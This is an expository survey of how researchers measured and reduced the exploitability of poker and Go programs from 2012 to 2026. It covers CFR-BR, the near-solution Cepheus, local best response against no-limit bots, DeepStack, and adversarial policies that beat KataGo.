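Davis tested two limit hold'em strategies from the same abstraction: an ordinary CFR solution and one built to be as unexploitable as possible in the real game. The opponents knew each strategy completely but differed in how finely they could distinguish hands. Those that could distinguish every hand won far more from the ordinary solution. Opponents that distinguished hands only coarsely won more from the second strategy, even when their abstraction was about twice as large as the one that had produced both strategies.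 So an opponent needed a very detailed view of the game to take advantage of most of the ordinary solution's exploitability.

This is good evidence that exploitability is a poor predictor of who will win a tournament. It is less clear whether exploitability is also a poor measure of how safe a program is. Waugh's strategies and most of the 2010 entries were not designed to exploit their opponents, so their results are little help in predicting how a program would do against one designed to exploit it.

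Davis tested opponents that learn, with mixed results. One used a general search method called UCT, which plays sample games and gradually concentrates on the actions that have done best. After more than 50 million samples, it was still losing 41 mb/g to a CFR strategy that was exploitable for 282 mb/g. Another learner built a model of the same strategy from records of its play in simulated games, then computed a best response to the model in a small abstract game. It was ahead after fewer than 100,000 games and less than a minute of computing.

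A human opponent would find that hard to copy. The 2008 match against Polaris lasted only 6,000 hands, and players see their opponent's cards only at a showdown. A rival programmer with a large archive of complete hand records would find it much easier. An opponent could also come out ahead while winning far less than the full 282.

Another of Davis's experiments provides the best argument for keeping exploitability as a measure. Davis trained a strategy specifically to do well against a learner of the second kind that had seen 10,000 games. After enough training, it did better against that learner than a near-equilibrium strategy did. Yet a best response could win more than 1,000 mb/g from it, even when restricted to the small abstract game in which Davis had trained it. That is more than the strategy would have lost by folding every hand. Exploitability always reflects a weakness of that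 size, but a test against limited opponents can miss it if only a slightly better opponent would find it.

Davis recommends keeping exploitability and using it alongside several of the weaker tests. There are infinitely many such tests, and Davis leaves open how to choose the ones that matter.

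## Lowering exploitability in limit hold'em and estimating it in larger games, 2012 to 2026

In 2012, Johanson again offered to measure the exploitability of any limit hold'em program entered in that year's competition, to see how much the field had improved in two years. He published figures for four programs, along with their match results against Eric Jackson's program Slumbot.

| Program | Exploitability (mb/g) | Against Slumbot (mb/g) |
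|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 90.9 | 0 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | 106.0 | −4 ± 3 |
| ZBot | 249.4 | −21 ± 4 |
| Littlerock | 324.2 | −18 ± 3 |

Slumbot was the least exploitable of the four and also won both the run-off and the total bankroll event. The two programs measured under the same name in both years became less exploitable, with Hyperborean.IRO going from 135 to 106 mb/g and Littlerock from 422 to 324. A best response could still beat the champion by almost twice the win rate a professional aims for.

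### Training against a best response

The Alberta group already had a way to get much less exploitable strategies from the same abstractions. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced the CFR-BR algorithm. One player uses an abstraction and updates its strategy by CFR as usual. The other sees the actual cards and, on every iteration, plays a best response to the first player's current strategy.

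Ordinary CFR overfits because it prepares a strategy for an opponent who sees only the buckets. In CFR-BR, the opponent exploits weaknesses that the buckets would have hidden, and the abstracted player loses money immediately, so moving closer to equilibrium makes the strategy less exploitable in the real game. The result approaches the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction allows, and the 2009 theorem on unabstracted opponents shows that refining the abstraction cannot make that strategy more exploitable. CFR's guarantee still holds because it only requires both players' average regret to shrink, and a player who best-responds on every iteration never has positive regret.

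Implemented directly, the method would need a 76-processor-day calculation on each of many iterations. Johanson and colleagues avoided this by dealing one random flop and turn per iteration and computing a best response only for the play after those cards. They could then discard that response. Before the turn, the opponent learns by CFR, using the actual cards rather than an abstraction. This opponent takes about 1 GB of memory, while running CFR with a completely unabstracted opponent would take 140 TB.

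| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR (mb/g) | CFR-BR (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, each split again every round | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets per round, imperfect recall | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 37.2 |

The last CFR-BR figure was 41.2 mb/g when the paper appeared and fell to 37.2 with more computation. In the ten-bucket game, the buckets accounted for less than a third of the 305 mb/g, and the rest came from training against the wrong opponent. Even a two-bucket abstraction produced a strategy, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, that was exploitable by 218 mb/g, less than five of the seven programs measured from the 2010 competition.

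The CFR-BR strategies were less exploitable but played worse against ordinary opponents. In the two smaller abstractions, they lost between 17 and 26 mb/g to the CFR strategies built from the same buckets. This is expected because the CFR strategy is close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no strategy using those buckets can beat it by much. The CFR-BR strategies also lost more than their CFR counterparts to Hyperborean's 2011 program, which used an abstraction a hundred times larger. Alberta's 2012 competition entry, exploitable for 106 mb/g, was clearly not the new 37 mb/g strategy, perhaps because of this weaker play.

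The group hoped that CFR-BR might get close enough to equilibrium to count as solving the game, and set a target of 1 mb/g. In 2012 it tried an abstraction that merged only equivalent suits in the first three rounds and used about two million buckets on the river. The run took roughly 2 TB of memory and 1,024 processor cores. Progress nearly stopped at 26.6 mb/g, and Johanson thought it might eventually have reached 25. The researchers concluded that this kind of abstraction would not reach 1 mb/g at a manageable size.

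### Solving limit hold'em

The alternative was to give up lossy abstraction. With equivalent suits merged, limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, about 2,400 times as many as Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction. Storing the usual CFR totals for all of them would take 262 TB.

Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer who worked with the Alberta group, supplied a faster algorithm, CFR+, and a compression scheme. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly early on can build up a large negative regret, which later gains must cancel before the player tries the action again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the player returns to an action as soon as it starts to look useful. It also goes through the whole game on every iteration instead of sampling parts of it. In practice, its latest strategy was good enough to use, which removed the need to store an average. Together with compression,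 this reduced storage to 10.9 TB, spread over the disks of a 200-computer cluster.

The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days and used 900 processor-core years. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, was exploitable by 0.986 mb/g. Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin announced the result in *Science* in January 2015. They had checked it with the 2011 best-response algorithm, and from the same calculation they found that the small blind wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mb/g with perfect play.

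Cepheus is not an exact equilibrium, so the researchers called the game "essentially" solved and defined the term using a hypothetical opponent. This opponent plays the perfect counter-strategy without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. At Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mb/g, the opponent should expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but the standard deviation over that many hands is about 39,000, which leaves roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind. The researchers' cutoff was 5%, which corresponds to an exploitability of about 1.05 mb/g, and they rounded it down to 1.

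The definition is somewhat arbitrary, because a computer could play far more than 61 million hands and detect the difference. But the remaining weakness is of no practical use to a human opponent.

### A lower bound for no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in the annual competition has more than 10^160 decision points, so no exact method, including the 2011 algorithm, can measure a strategy's exploitability in it. Researchers can still get a lower bound by searching for an opponent that wins as much as possible against the strategy.

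Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a cheap one called local best response. It has access to the tested program's action probabilities but not to its cards, and it plays ordinary hands as follows:

1. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the program acts, it updates these probabilities in the same way as the 2011 algorithm, then rescales them to add up to one.
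3. On its own turn, it works out its chance of winning if both players simply check or call to the end, and uses this to value a call.
4. For each bet size on a fixed list, it works out how often the program would fold and how its own hand would do against the hands that stay in.
5. It takes the most valuable action, or folds if nothing is worth more than zero.

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is no bet to match, and local best response has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 3 big blinds. If local best response bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, but the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold is only 15%. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 10) = 3.8 big blinds, so local best response bluffs.

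The method looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. A true best response would plan for later rounds, so the method can miss much of a program's exploitability. Its average winnings are still a valid lower bound on that exploitability, because it plays by the rules and cannot see the program's cards.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older Alberta programs and the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1.

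| Program | Lost when the attacker could only call or fold (mb/g) | Most lost in any setting (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Folding every hand loses 750 mb/g in this game too, so all four programs lost at least four times as much as they would have by always folding. In the competition, average margins among the top three programs were under 24 mb/g. Most of the losses to the attacker seem to come from merging cards. The 2014 Hyperborean lost its 4,789 mb/g to an attacker that used only bet sizes from the program's own abstract game, so the program never had to translate an unfamiliar bet.

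Giving the attacker more options did not always help it. With 56 bet sizes, it won 763 mb/g from Slumbot when it could bet from the start and 3,763 mb/g when it had to check or call until the turn. The method is greedy and bets too early, before it has learned much about the program's hand and before the pot is large.

### DeepStack and the meaning of a failed attack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described a no-limit program that doesn't prepare a complete strategy in advance. At each decision, it solves the part of the game just ahead and uses a neural network to estimate each hand's value beyond that point. It always works from its actual cards. After a correction for luck, it beat a pool of 33 professionals by 486 ± 40 mb/g over nearly 45,000 hands.

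Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues reported, by between 383 and 775 mb/g. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross card-reading errors of the earlier programs, but it gives no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. It shows only that the exploitability is at least −383 mb/g, which was already known because exploitability can't be negative.

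Lisý and Bowling had already found a case where local best response missed a known weakness. They tested a program that distinguished all cards but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Using the same four actions, local best response lost 536 mb/g to the program, while an exact best response limited to those actions won 90 mb/g. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mb/g, because the program handled unfamiliar bets badly.

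A mathematical guarantee also limits the exploitability of DeepStack's general method if the network's estimates are accurate and the program does enough computation. The version that played the professionals considered only a few bet sizes so that it could run at human speed, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. They also say their tests show only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search, not that it has none.

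### Learning to attack

*Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), replaced the hand-written poker rules with a learning program. Once one player's strategy is fixed, beating it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which a program can learn to solve by trial and error. The attacker combines a neural network with a search that consults the target's strategy. In games with hidden cards, it samples the target's possible cards from their exact probabilities. The paper cites the 2011 poker work for exact exploitability and presents its method as a generalisation of local best response.

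In Leduc hold'em and the dice game Liar's Dice, where exact answers are available, the learned attacker found between 86% and 99.6% of the possible gain. Its results against trivial strategies in hold'em were mixed. It found 99% of the exact figure against random play, compared with 65% for local best response, but only 69% against a program that always calls, compared with 99% for local best response. It is also slow, taking 150 seconds in Leduc, where an exact best response takes 30 microseconds.

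Exploitability alone is not very informative in chess and Go. A strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since both can lose every game. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. Their attacker learned to beat a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves to play Go, by exploiting a mistake in how the program judged the end of the game. In chess, the attacker beat only an early, weak version. They think it failed against later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. An attack that fails for this reason doesn't show that the target is safe either.

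### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, moving to stronger versions as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

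The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. When the unpatched KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the new attacker won 72% of games.

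Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They resemble a best response to a poker program, which can win a lot from that program and do poorly against other strategies. Wang and colleagues cite the 2011 paper, Lisý and Bowling, and Timbers and colleagues, and describe an attacker's results as a lower bound on exploitability. Their technique comes from earlier attacks on simulated robots and from AlphaZero's training method, not from the poker algorithms.

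Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used the same attack method to test three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

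The program trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker. After further training, a slight variant of the same attack won 92% of games. The table shows how other new attacks did against the first two defences. More search by the defender generally makes an attack less successful.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
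| Added positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched deeply, but Tseng and colleagues could still train the new attacker in the fourth row with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. After nine rounds, the defender could reliably beat the earlier attackers with modest search, so it would have looked safe if tested only against them.

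### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Small poker games are still the usual setting for measuring exploitability exactly. *BluffJAX* (October 2026), a collection of hidden-information games, includes exact results for Leduc hold'em and the three-card game Kuhn poker. Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's stored totals with a neural network, came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn after 100 iterations but did poorly in Leduc. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that adapt to their opponents, also uses Leduc and calls it a standard testbed.

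Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to recognise and exploit weak opponents from the hands it had already played against them. In Leduc it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against a set of deliberately flawed strategies, and about half that when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it. They computed best responses to the flawed strategies to find the most that could be won from them. To check that the program had not become weak, they played it against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. That check does not rule out a large weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, but any opponent who notices can win every round.

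In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues released exact exploitability calculations for five larger games and compared learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods built on CFR and other game-theoretic ideas did no better than generic reinforcement learning, which many researchers had assumed would fail in such games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a new method, VRPO, that reached exploitability more than 15% below every alternative tested, in games over ten thousand times the size of Leduc. These games still had to fit in memory. For larger ones, the paper describes head-to-head play as the standard measure, as it was in poker before 2011.

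*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses to check game-playing algorithms that language models devise. It does so because testing against a fixed set of opponents can reward a program that exploits those opponents' quirks but is easy to beat itself.

When exploitability is impractical to calculate exactly, some researchers train an attacker instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, attackers won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but 0.25 is only a lower bound on how much an attacker could win.
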